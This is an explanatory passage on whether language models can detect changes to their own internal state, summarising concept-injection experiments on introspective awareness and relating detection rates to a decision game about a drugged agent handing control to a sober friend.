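### Whether language models notice changes to themselves

Researchers can test this directly in language models, because they can alter a model in precise ways and then ask it about the change. Two abilities are easy to confuse, though an agent can have either without the other. One is detecting that something has changed its state, as when a person notices that she feels drunk. The other is predicting how a change will affect its choices, as when a sober person predicts that drinking will make her a worse driver.

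Most of the recent experiments test detection, with a method called concept injection. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, introduced it in October 2025, in work that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers record the activations for text about some concept, such as amphitheatres, and subtract those for neutral text. The difference is a vector $v_c$ that stands for the concept. They then add it to the model's activations *h* while the model is working on something else:

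$$h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The researchers tell the model that they may have injected a thought, and ask whether it notices one and, if so, what the thought is about.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both now more than a year old, noticed an injected concept in about 20% of trials and almost never claimed to notice one when there was none. They succeeded only when the injection was at the right strength. At high strengths, the model became absorbed in the concept and talked about it without recognising that anything had happened, which the experimenters compared to brain damage. In some trials, it denied noticing anything, began talking about the concept, and only then reported an injected thought. It may have inferred the injection from its own words, much as a player might infer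 from the buttons she presses that someone has drugged her.

A model can also detect that something is wrong without identifying what. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) injected 821 concepts into two openly available models, Qwen and Llama, at various layers and strengths, and scored separately whether a model reported an injection and whether it named the right concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes work from the same year in which Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detect something unusual but make up an answer about what it is. They also examined the less impressive explanation that an injection makes ordinary text look improbable to the model, which reports this oddness without any access to its own state.

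A model may also register more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while a model processed an earlier part of a conversation, removed the injection, and then asked about it. In the basic version of the experiment, the model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not they had injected anything. But the injection shifted the probabilities of its answers, and signs of detection were clearer in its middle layers.

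Training helps a great deal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa raised a model's detection rate to 95.5%, with no false alarms, by giving it a small amount of extra training. The model also named 71.2% of concepts that weren't in its training.

If someone drugs an agent without its knowledge, the agent would benefit from being able to detect the drug. Suppose the drug affects only the agent's presses, and the agent can again hand the panel to the sober friend, who keeps a quarter of the rewards and leaves the agent 3.75. Without detection, the drugged agent keeps the panel and gets 0.5. If it detects the drug 20% of the time and then calls the friend, it averages 0.2 × 3.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.15. With a detection rate of 95.5%, it averages 3.60. False alarms would reduce the agent's reward, because a sober agent that calls the friend gets 3.75 instead of 5.

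All of this assumes that the agent knows how the drug affects its presses. An agent that detects the drug but still expects to press correctly will keep the panel because it expects to earn 5. It will actually earn 0.5, the same as an agent that noticed nothing. Detection doesn't help in the original pill game, because the agent is sober when it makes the decision that matters and has to predict how it will choose after it swallows the pill.

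Concept injection provides little evidence about that kind of prediction. In a comparable test, experimenters would describe an injection to an unaltered model, ask which option it would choose afterwards, and then make the injection and compare the prediction with the choice. They would also need to give a second model the same description and ask it to predict the first model's choices. If the second model predicted them equally well, the result would show only a general understanding of injections, not special knowledge of itself on the first model's part. That general understanding would still be enough for deciding about a pill.

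Editing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, might damage its ability to notice the edit. An injection leaves the weights unchanged, so whatever ability the model has to detect it remains intact. A high detection rate for injections is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice an edit to its weights. The model may have to rely on what it could predict before the edit or on a comparison with an unedited copy.
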